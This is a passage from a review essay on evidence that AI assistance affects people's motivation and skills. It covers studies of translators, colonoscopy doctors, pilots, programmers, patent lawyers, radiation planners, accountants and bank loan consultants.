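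Before they began, half of these translators gave the lowest possible rating when asked whether they liked post-editing, and the only one who expected it to be engaging had never done any. These expectations may have lowered the later scores.

The design of the tool affects how post-editing feels. In the interactive experiment, the difference was about half a point to a point on a scale from −3 to +3. For the game translators, even the better version felt worse than translating from scratch. Literary translators in other experiments also preferred to work from scratch, in one case even after learning that post-editing had made them faster.

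### Pointing out likely errors

Another way to change the tool is to highlight the words that are probably wrong, so that post-editors don't have to check every sentence equally closely. In the main part of *QE4PE*, 24 professionals, half working into Italian and half into Dutch, post-edited the same medical abstracts and social media posts. One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights from software trained on errors that people had marked in machine translations, and a third saw highlights where the translation system itself had been uncertain. The fourth saw highlights on words that at least two out of three other translators had changed, which are roughly the best highlights possible.

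None of these highlights made the translators consistently faster, even the ones based on human corrections. A translator's usual speed mattered far more, and the type of text also made a difference. Compared with their later work without highlights, two-thirds of the translators who had them took up to twice as long on medical abstracts, and the same proportion were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check highlighted medical terms but can quickly fix highlighted problems of style.

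Italian translators who saw highlights also changed more than twice as much text as those who did not, while Dutch translators who saw them changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may be involved, but with only three translators for each kind of highlight in each language, personal habits could have produced much of the pattern.

The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, for example by reversing a statement or altering a number, and translators who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. Most translators still said that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called them "more of an eye distraction".

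The 2026 experiment tested whether translators welcome highlights more when they come with corrections. Eight professionals post-edited news and medical texts from English into Dutch with no help, with two kinds of highlight, or with highlights that showed a language model's suggested correction when the translator pointed at them. Again, none of these aids made the translators faster or improved overall quality. Yet six of the eight thought the suggested corrections had sped them up, and seven thought the corrections had improved the translation. Translators accepted about half of the suggestions on average, with individual rates from 27% to 77%.

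The most worrying result is that post-editors working without help fixed only 62.5% of the serious errors planted in the text, even though they were experienced professionals with no deadline. They fixed about 91% with highlights and 84% with highlights plus corrections. The counts printed beside these percentages don't match them, but they show the same improvement. Someone translating from scratch would seldom introduce a stray "not", so this risk seems to come with the draft. The result fits the idea of automation bias, but the evidence is limited because the experiment had only eight participants and 16 planted errors.

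Highlights would probably help less in ordinary work than they did here. The error-finding software missed five of the 16 planted errors and the language model missed six, so the researchers marked the missing ones by hand. Without those added marks, a serious error might be even easier to overlook, because the marks elsewhere would suggest that the rest of the sentence was safe. Some translators in *QE4PE* guarded against this by ignoring the highlights and checking every sentence.

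The experiment gives mixed evidence about confidence. Five of the eight translators felt surer of their choices when they saw a suggested correction, and one compared it to a sparring partner. Highlights without a suggestion made some of them doubt what they knew, particularly on unfamiliar news topics. The Dutch experimenters found that a wrong suggestion bothered people less than a wrong highlight, since they could treat the suggestion as a matter of taste and move on.

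### The next task

These ratings all concern tasks done with the machine. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens afterwards in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, published in *Scientific Reports*. Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do a task because it is interesting, not for pay or praise. In four online experiments, more than 3,500 people did office-style tasks such as writing a social media post, drafting an email or thinking up ideas. Some used generative AI for one task and then did a different one alone, while others did both alone.

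The AI improved people's work while they used it, making their performance reviews, for instance, longer and more analytical. The improvement did not carry over to the next task. When they switched to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%, while both changed little among people who had worked alone throughout. But people who had used the AI regained some sense of control once they worked without it.

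One explanation is contrast, since writing unaided seems slow after watching a program do it in seconds. Another is that the AI did the interesting part of the task, which left people less engaged. Translators often switch between post-editing and translating in the same week, so if contrast is the explanation, post-editing might spoil the translation work they still enjoy.

The video game experiment gives some reason to think that the drop in motivation Wu found is smaller for work that people value. The order of the tasks rotated, so many of the translators worked from scratch after post-editing, and they still rated working from scratch by far the best. They had chosen translation as a career, whereas few of Wu's participants probably cared much about a social media post written for an online study. Nobody seems to have repeated Wu's design with translators, though.

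A widely cited 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that an AI tool made materials scientists more productive but less satisfied. MIT disavowed the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or findings.

### Ten hours and ten years

In the longest of these experiments, each translator worked for under ten hours over two weeks, which is less than two working days for a full-time post-editor. That is long enough to learn a tool and, as the interactive experiment showed, to start enjoying it more, but too short to become bored with it or to experience making the same correction, such as to "sala virtual", a thousand times.

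Briva-Iglesias paid by the hour, and the Dutch translators in the 2026 experiment earned towards the top of their market's rates, so nobody lost money by taking care over a sentence. These terms make the experiments useful for isolating the task itself, but they probably also make post-editing look more pleasant than it is at a discounted rate per word.

The interactive experiments also excluded veteran translators, who were the least willing to post-edit in the surveys. Briva-Iglesias chose translators with one to five years' experience because they will have to deal with these tools for longest. That is a sensible reason, but these translators have had less time to build an identity around writing every sentence themselves.

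The largest gap in this evidence concerns skill loss. Every translator in these experiments already had their skills and returned to their usual work between sessions. Skills that fade through disuse take months or years to do so, so a two-week comparison of tools would show no loss even if Bainbridge were right.

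## Tests of professional skill without the tool

Nobody appears to have tested translators' unaided work before and after a year or more of post-editing. The closest evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and there is also some evidence on airline pilots, patent lawyers and programmers.

A before-and-after test needs a comparison group. Suppose reviewers who don't know who wrote what score a group of translators at 80 out of 100, then at 76 after two years of heavy post-editing. Similar translators who kept working from scratch go from 80 to 79. The post-editors would probably have lost one point anyway, so the estimated harm from post-editing is three points. A researcher without the second group would attribute all four points to post-editing. The researcher could also miss harm, because if everyone improves with experience, post-editors can fall behind while their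 own scores rise.

The two tests must also use different texts, and if the second text is harder, the lower scores can be mistaken for lost skill. Medical researchers have a similar problem, since no two patients are alike, but hospitals perform some procedures so often that researchers can average results over hundreds of patients.

### Three studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.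 The software helps only with spotting polyps, so a doctor who uses it still does far more of the job than a post-editor does.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

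Researchers often express such a change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of examinations in which doctors found one divided by the number in which they did not. These odds fell from about 0.40 to 0.29, a ratio of 0.73. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Budzyń and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

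*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. It matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of detections to see whether performance changed over time. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their examinations before the software arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, while doctors with lower rates showed no significant change in those rooms.

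Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors at three clinics in Norway perform colonoscopies without AI software, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

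| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | One centre, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations analysed | 1,443 | 4,712 | 5,013 |
| Unassisted work took place | On some dates, with the software in use on others | In some rooms, with the software in use in others | After the clinics removed the software |
| Counted as a detection | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
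| Detection without the software | 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over three years | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | None, as the study tracked a trend | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the field evidence that people lose unaided skill as one contested observational study, meaning the Polish one. That description leaves out the Japanese and Norwegian results, which address the same question and are evidence against such a loss.

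### Why the colonoscopy results differ

The Norwegian researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, whose size the doctor estimated by eye. Critics of the software say it mostly finds tiny polyps that rarely become dangerous. If doctors who got used to it became worse at spotting only the tiny ones, the change would show up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one. Some of the Polish figures fit this explanation. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before the software arrived and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. Both are rare, though, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in either.

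In the Polish study, the average number of adenomas per examination and the detection rate both fell by about a fifth, the average from 0.54 to 0.43. The drop in the average was not statistically significant, and some critics argue that a real loss of skill should have reduced it too. But the confidence interval for the average only just includes zero, so this looks more like the same decline, measured less precisely, than like evidence against it.

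Exposure to the software also differed, as the Polish doctors alternated between working with it and without it, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may be stronger during exposure and may disappear afterwards. The last phase of their study would have obscured a brief decline, because it combined each doctor's first unassisted examinations with ones from weeks or months later.

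An eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on, presumably because they relied on the software's box to draw their attention. Doctors with this habit might also search less widely on days without the software. That would explain how people with decades of experience could get worse within three months, which seems too fast for them to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. It would also resemble the results of Wu's experiments, in which people who went back to working alone after using AI were more bored and less motivated. Most translators who post-edit also translate, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors than to that of the Norwegians.

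The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose, because the software didn't help them. They detected polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had it and in 26.7% while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors dislike such tools, and some found the software's alert sound disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it.

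The proportion of women among the Polish patients also fell, from 62% before the software arrived to 55% afterwards. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate and cannot explain its decline. Zhou is more concerned about differences that the researchers did not record, especially how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If the clinics became busier and doctors hurried, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who had unassisted examinations were chosen at random.

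In Norway, patients returning for checks after earlier polyps made up 8.0% of those the experienced doctors saw in the last phase, down from 11.4% in the first. Doctors find polyps in about half of these patients, so the change probably explains some of the small dip in the detection rate from 28.3% to 27.2%. The odds ratio of 0.93 does not adjust for this change.

In Japan, ordinary learning over three years might have hidden a slow loss of skill. All three studies are open to this kind of error because they lack a comparison group of doctors who never had the software. The Japanese team also included developers of the software, as *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an otherwise favourable editorial about the study, acknowledges. The editorial attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that every doctor in the Polish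 group had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The confidence intervals of the Polish and Norwegian results for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both results are compatible with a true odds ratio of 0.8. For doctors who started at 28.4%, that ratio would mean a fall to about 24%. The two estimates differ by about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, just below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. This calculation is rough because the studies measured different things and only the Polish ratio adjusts for differences between patients.

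Individual doctors' results also changed far more than the averages did. One experienced Norwegian doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, although the second doctor had only 47 examinations in the last phase. The Polish study had too few examinations per doctor to show whether a few doctors accounted for the decline. A small or temporary loss of unaided detection therefore seems quite possible, but a large and lasting one seems unlikely.

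Budzyń and colleagues also asked whether a loss of this kind might have made the software look better than it is. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. If using the software makes doctors worse at working without it, some of that gap comes from a lower baseline. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without checking which doctors in each trial had already used the software. Experiments on post-editing could have the same flaw, because the translators who work from scratch in them have often been post-editing for years.

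### Help that did not teach

The less experienced Norwegian doctors are more relevant to never-skilling. The software raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last after the doctors stopped using it.

Most of the apparent improvement in the last phase, when the rate was 36.3%, came from a change in who was doing the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates, out of seven, performed only 56 examinations between them in that phase. The other four went from 37.5% before the software to 38.8% after it. The odds ratio is only 1.03 because it allows for differences between doctors.

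These doctors had each already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so they were not complete beginners. Neither practice nor the software measurably improved their unaided detection over the roughly year and a half between the first phase and the last. A tool can evidently improve newcomers' results without teaching them much, and an employer who looked only at the assisted results would not notice.

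### Pilots

Airline pilots have flown highly automated aircraft for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched on. Their hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, although many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

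Margondai and colleagues treat this as the best-established pattern of skill loss under automation. However, nobody had measured the same pilots before they flew automated aircraft, so the study shows which skills were weak but not how strong they used to be.

A later experiment casts some doubt on how well pilots retain hand-flying skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots make a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. This supports Bainbridge's argument that skills depend on use, though long-haul pilots practise less partly because their flights are longer, not only because of automation.

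Translation involves very little physical skill, so the pilots' mental tasks, on which they did worse, are the more useful comparison. Keeping track of an aircraft's position without a map is somewhat like keeping a whole document in mind, which the translators LeBlanc studied said their software made harder. Researchers could usefully test whether long-term post-editors have more trouble with consistency across a text than with individual sentences. The pilots' results make that a reasonable guess, but flying and translating are too different to support a stronger conclusion.

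### Programmers learning something new

The studies of doctors and pilots mostly concern people who already had the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire a new skill while AI is helping them. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew, and gave a random half access to an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

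The programmers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who worked without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check a machine's work. Those with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. About a dozen handed it the writing or the debugging, either from the start or increasingly as they went along, and averaged below 40%. Another dozen or so kept asking for explanations, asked conceptual questions and solved the errors themselves, or had it write code and then made sure they understood it. They averaged 65% or more, about the same as the people with no AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that participants chose these ways of working themselves, so the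 comparison is only descriptive. More curious or able programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

The programmers took the quiz minutes after the task, so it doesn't show what either group remembered a month later. But an experienced translator who post-edits in an unfamiliar field faces a similar situation. A post-editor who accepts "sala virtual" for "virtual ward" is like the programmers who delegated. One who looks up what British hospitals mean by the term is closer to the programmers who asked for explanations, and only that translator has reason to expect to know it next time.

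Yao cites some evidence in the other direction, from a call centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025). When the company's AI assistant was out of service, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned from its suggestions, or simply improved with more months in the job. Speed in answering customers is also a narrower measure of skill than a quiz.

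### Patent lawyers after three months

In the most informative experiment on working professionals, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months after randomly choosing which of them would get an AI drafting tool. A patent lawyer describes an invention and writes claims that define what the patent protects. A polished sentence can still cause trouble if its scope doesn't match the invention, as Nordqvist (2026) observes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Post-editors face a similar risk with fluent machine translation.

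Under the plan that Autor (2025) registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lawyers received an inventor's notes, figures and a main claim, and wrote five to eight further claims and a detailed description. They also corrected ("redlined") two sample drafts. They could spend up to four hours in total over a week. Raters who did not know which lawyers had the tool scored the work from 1 to 5 on qualities such as technical accuracy, clarity and legal strength.

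| Task | Lawyers | Advantage of the AI group (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting with the tool, day 10 | All | 0.34 |
| Drafting with the tool, day 90 | All | 0.38 |
| Redlining without the tool, day 90 | All | 0.32 |
| Redlining without the tool, day 90 | Seven or more years' experience | 0.45 |
| Redlining without the tool, day 90 | Under seven years' experience | No average gain |

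The figure of 0.32 for all lawyers comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). On average, three months with the tool did not harm lawyers' unaided reviewing, and it seems to have improved senior lawyers' reviewing. Juniors gained more than seniors while they had the tool, but as a group they kept none of the gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (2026) adds that the juniors had more strong results and more weak ones than the control group. Autor and colleagues suggest that the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Autor told *Fortune* that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, 2026).

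Only 24 juniors did the unaided task, seven of them in the control group, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could not have detected whether juniors gained as much as the seniors or lost as much. The split into strong and weak scores is even less certain, because seven people are too few to estimate how much unassisted juniors' scores normally vary.

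Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished everything. If lawyers who did badly with the tool were more likely to drop out, the results would make it look better than it is. Google paid for the experiment and supplied the tool, six of the seven researchers work there, and the firms draft patents for the company. The registered plan put twice as many people in the AI group as in the control group, partly to meet Google's goals for gaining users. None of this makes the results wrong, and the blind scoring is a safeguard, but a replication without Google would be valuable.

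Redlining is a reviewing task, and a lawyer who spends three months checking an AI tool's drafts is practising something very similar, so the seniors' gain may come from that practice. The AI group was also trained to use the tool, which may have helped. The test did not measure whether either group could still write a patent application as well as before. The equivalent result for translators would be that experienced post-editors get better at revising a colleague's translation, which is plausible and could happen even if their own drafting declined. A full test of deskilling would have to include both revising and drafting.

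The seniors' gain is evidence against the simplest worry about experts, that using the tool erodes everyone's skill. It fits the view of Oettl and colleagues, who were optimistic about experienced doctors and more worried about newcomers. But three months is a short time, and the same lawyers might do worse after three years of writing almost nothing themselves.

### Competitive programmers over several years

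Yao's own study covers a much longer period but does not observe AI use directly. It follows 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on problems and enter contests. Each user has a rating based on contest results, as in chess. Users can practise with AI, and for most of the period no rule banned it in contests.

Yao infers AI use from three patterns: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Pasting in AI-written programs would produce these patterns. Greater programming skill might too, but before AI tools existed, higher-rated users showed these patterns slightly less than others did.

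Some of the users also appear on the rosters of two international competitions, one for university teams and one for school pupils. Both admit people through qualifying rounds and hold supervised finals without AI. Yao compared how ratings changed after ChatGPT's release for users on these rosters and for other users. Each figure below is the difference in rating gain associated with a one-unit increase in the AI-like habits, after adjusting for the user's earlier rating.

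| First rated contest | Not on a roster | On a roster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 to 2018 | −3.8 | −2.7 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −10.7 | −0.2 |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −23.1 | +13.7 |

Among people not on the rosters, those with stronger AI-like habits improved less, and the gap was widest for those who started after AI coding tools appeared. Across everyone not on the rosters, a one standard deviation increase in these habits was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain of 300. Among people on the rosters, the estimate was +13.7 with a standard error of about 17, so the link could not be distinguished from zero.

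Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do the practice for them and learn little, while others use it alongside their own effort and learn faster. The qualifying rounds keep out the first group. Yao uses "erosion" to mean never-skilling, or failing to acquire a skill in the first place, and the study offers no evidence that anyone lost a skill they already had. The closest precedent is chess, where training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The comparison is limited because a chess computer replaces the opponent, and the player still does the thinking.

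The team competition is a stricter test because contestants cannot use AI. Among people who started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like habits were on teams that solved more problems. This fits Yao's account, since everyone in that group had already passed the qualifying rounds. But the evidence is thin, because the result is only marginally significant (p = 0.055), the group has just 67 people, and the scores are for teams of three, not individuals.

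Yao also reports several findings that weaken the link with AI. Practice habits began to diverge between older and newer users before ChatGPT, with no sudden change at its release. At the same stage of their careers, people who started just before the AI tools and people who started afterwards solved problems on the first try at almost identical rates. The difference between the newest and oldest users was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct answer, and absent on the easiest ones. A gradual change in how people practise might explain much of this without AI.

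People on the rosters were also more likely to stop practising (43% against 34%), which removed them from the analysis. Allowing for this, the difference between the two groups could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points per unit. Yao therefore calls the comparison suggestive.

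## Long-term case studies in cancer care, accounting and banking

Tests of unaided skill show little about how people come to depend on a tool, whether they notice a change in themselves, or what their employer does about it. Researchers have studied these questions in a hospital system that was introducing software to plan cancer treatment, an accounting firm that had just stopped using a program its staff relied on, and a bank whose software had taken over lending decisions. None of the studies scored anyone's unaided work, so any evidence of lost skill comes from what people reported or what the researchers saw.

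### A year with a radiation-planning system

Radiation treatment for cancer needs a plan that gives the tumour a high dose while sparing the organs around it. A radiation oncologist directs the treatment, a dosimetrist works out the plan, and a medical physicist looks after the machines. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a North American hospital system with five sites through its first 12 months of routine use of a commercial AI system they call RadPlan. RadPlan drafts a plan, and clinicians review and adjust it, so the work is much like post-editing.

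The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews over the year and five workshops. They also logged how people used the system and observed 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked.

At first, planning became 15% faster, plans improved slightly, and clinicians reported feeling more confident. One administrator called the numbers "gold". At the first workshop, in month two, a few people mentioned that shortcuts were creeping in. By month three, clinicians were complaining that their intuition was getting rusty. A senior oncologist said that a faulty plan for a complex case used to set off an inner alarm, and that this now happened less often.

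The researchers also saw habits change. One dosimetrist, who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's version. Plan quality stayed within acceptable limits, so the change did not show up in the hospital's figures. Ehsan and colleagues call such changes "asymptomatic", like the early stage of a disease. But drawing up fewer plans may also be a sensible response to a good first draft, and it does not by itself show that the dosimetrist had become less able.

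Clinicians' trust in the system varied from case to case. Even sceptics thought it reasonable to accept its plans for simple tumours, but one senior oncologist ignored it altogether for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it on complex cases too.

From about month six the complaints became more concrete. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier. In one workshop the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without RadPlan. They managed it, but they took longer than they used to and were uncomfortable. This is the closest the study came to a test, but it is weak evidence because Ehsan and colleagues report no earlier timings to compare with and no scores for the plans. They also attribute the one remark they quote from the exercise, about having "unlearned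 some optimizations", to a participant coded as a physicist.

Clinicians at first described RadPlan as a teammate or an assistant, but some later feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers". Some of the beginners Mao and Zheng interviewed similarly called themselves "word babysitters". According to Ehsan and colleagues, the clinicians were less afraid of being replaced than of keeping a job that had lost its meaning. Some expected managers to start treating them as expensive supervisors of the software, although no manager did so during the study.

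A minority took precautions. One clinician made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet cost almost nothing and made people form their own view before they saw the AI's output. The hospital did not organise or require any of this.

The researchers may have prompted some of the complaints. Their interview guide covered how "sharp" people's intuition felt and what they did to keep their skills from rusting, and they write that the early accounts confirmed their hypothesis. Many clinicians also distrusted AI from the start and saw the researchers as its representatives, until the team had spent months helping with AI projects without getting anything in return. People who already fear a tool may be quick to blame it for a bad day, though they may also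 be the first to notice a real decline in their skills.

### Showing who decided what, and why

After the first complaints, the researchers added a layer to RadPlan that they call Social Transparency. The screen now showed what colleagues had done in similar cases, including their names, dates and reasons, beside the system's dose predictions. Clinicians helped to design the layer in month three and had been using it for several weeks by month five or six. To prevent surveillance, only clinicians could see the records, and they could hide their names. The records were also kept separate from performance data.

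The layer supplied information that RadPlan lacked. For example, an international patient's visa can limit the choice of treatment. RadPlan might have no data on this, but a colleague's note on a similar patient would mention it. Clinicians said the notes helped them judge when to rely on the system. Seeing colleagues overrule it also made some of them suspicious of their own quick approvals. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. If that figure is right, these clinicians could still find the system's mistakes, at least when they worked together.

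Some clinicians said the layer had sharpened their manual skills, but dosimetrists reported being slower at manual planning in month nine, several months after it came into use, so it is hard to conclude that it protected those skills much. The layer may have slowed the decline, or it may have made people more attentive reviewers without maintaining their planning skills, since reading a colleague's reasons gives little practice at drawing up a plan. If the five sites had received the layer at different times, the researchers could have compared them, but they report no such comparison.

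Ehsan and colleagues concluded that the layer was not enough, and in the later workshops they and the clinicians developed a framework for protecting workers' expertise. It has three steps, which they call sense, contain and recover. For instance, the software flags a borderline plan that someone approved with a single click, a colleague reviews the case with the AI off, and the reviewer's reasons go on record. The framework also has questions for three groups:

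- Workers ask which parts of the job give it meaning, which skills are fading, and how they would recognise that they trust the system too much.
- Designers ask how the system will show its uncertainty, which tedious tasks it should take over, and how it will learn from corrections.
- Employers ask which decisions people should always make, how to use the time saved, and how staff can overrule the system without penalty.

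These questions led to measures such as a list of tasks never to automate and a monthly planning drill without AI, held in the time the AI saves.

The framework is also meant to protect jobs. The clinicians felt they could not openly confront management, and one said that unionising was illegal in their state, so they preferred measures that managers would accept as quality control. One oncologist already did a weekly session by hand and recorded it as "quality assurance for AI validation". Departments can also use records of the AI's mistakes to show that they need their staff, and Ehsan and colleagues report that one team prevented a staff cut this way. However, this use makes the records less reliable as a measure of the AI, because people who log its errors to save their jobs have a reason to overreport them.

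Ehsan and colleagues evaluated the framework in two workshops, one with seven new clinicians and staff and the other with ten people from software development. Each group invented a scenario and used the framework to work through it. Participants liked having shared terms for a worry they had found hard to explain to management, but warned that the routines would lapse unless they became part of existing checks. The benefits they described, such as feeling like a doctor again, were imagined for their scenario, so it is still unknown whether the framework preserves skill. The researchers propose pilots comparing teams with and without it.

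### How an accounting firm forgot a task

The accounting case covers a longer period and includes what happened after the software was gone. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied AccComp, their name for a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants' work included keeping records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars.

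Such assets lose value over time, and in AccComp's country a company's accounts and its tax return can show different amounts for that loss. For a €100,000 machine, the accounts might write off €10,000 in the first year and the tax return €25,000, and someone has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward. If nobody does, the mismatch grows for years and becomes hard to trace.

In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did all this automatically. Accountants entered the price of each asset and a method of depreciation, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. To preserve expertise, AccComp appointed one accountant to attend the vendor's courses and teach the others. The program could also show how it had calculated a figure.

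The program rarely made mistakes, and the accountants gradually stopped paying attention. They no longer followed the calculations or kept up with the tax rules, and one remembered tuning out during internal training. They sent off reports without checking them, though they were legally responsible for them, and copied the program's answers into their replies to the tax office. They rarely used the program's explanations. They were also happier at work because they had more time for other things.

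In 2015 AccComp's managers, who wanted a single accounting system, replaced the program with one that had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to do that work in Excel. The accountant with the special training was unhappy with the decision and soon left. Some months later the tax office and clients began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the accountants had not known that the old program was recording them. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the old program's vendor to reconstruct the figures.

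Rinta-Kahila and colleagues learned of this by accident when they went to AccComp in November 2016 to ask about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do the work unaided. The researchers followed this up until 2020, conducting 25 interviews in all with 16 people, including the program's vendor and an official of the national association of accounting firms.

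They explain the loss as two self-reinforcing loops. The first begins with a burdensome task, which people can make easier by mastering it, which is slow, or by giving it to software, which works at once. If they choose the software and nothing goes wrong, they become complacent and pay less attention. Their skill fades, so the task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software.

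The second loop involves management. Software lets the same staff do more work, and managers who see good results have little reason to insist on training. Attention and skill then decline further. At AccComp, external courses were compulsory only for the one appointed accountant, and nobody assessed what the others knew.

Bainbridge warned that highly reliable systems might need the most spending on training. This case helps explain why employers don't spend the money, since for seven years AccComp had no visible problem to justify the cost. The explanation feature also seems to have done some harm by reassuring accountants that they could look up the reasons whenever they needed them.

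Some of the apparent forgetting was probably never-skilling, or not having learned the skill in the first place. One accountant with long experience of fixed assets had lost skills, while two others, who joined in the program's early years, had never learned the finer points. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count both as skill erosion. The distinction matters for the remedy, since refresher courses are meant for people who once had the skills.

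The accountants recovered their skills. They worked backwards from old client files to see how the program had reached its figures, studied tax law and asked colleagues in other departments. AccComp made training compulsory and had them write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then automated some of the repetitive steps again, but this time expected the accountants to understand them.

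Only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves, and they described it afterwards, knowing the outcome. The evidence is still stronger than the hospital's in one respect, because the errors came to light through clients and a tax office, which had no stake in a claim about automation. The botched change of system may account for some of the errors, since managers didn't fully understand what the old program did and the best-informed accountant had left. Even so, accountants who had kept their skills would probably have known that the missing step existed. Practitioners at two other accounting firms found the explanation convincing, which suggests that they recognised the pattern, though not necessarily from experience at their own firms.

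### Loan consultants who no longer decide on loans

At the bank, loan consultants lost the power to decide on loans. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a large banking group that lends to private customers in Germany. In 2019 they interviewed 64 people: 39 loan consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 representatives of the company that supplied its AI system.

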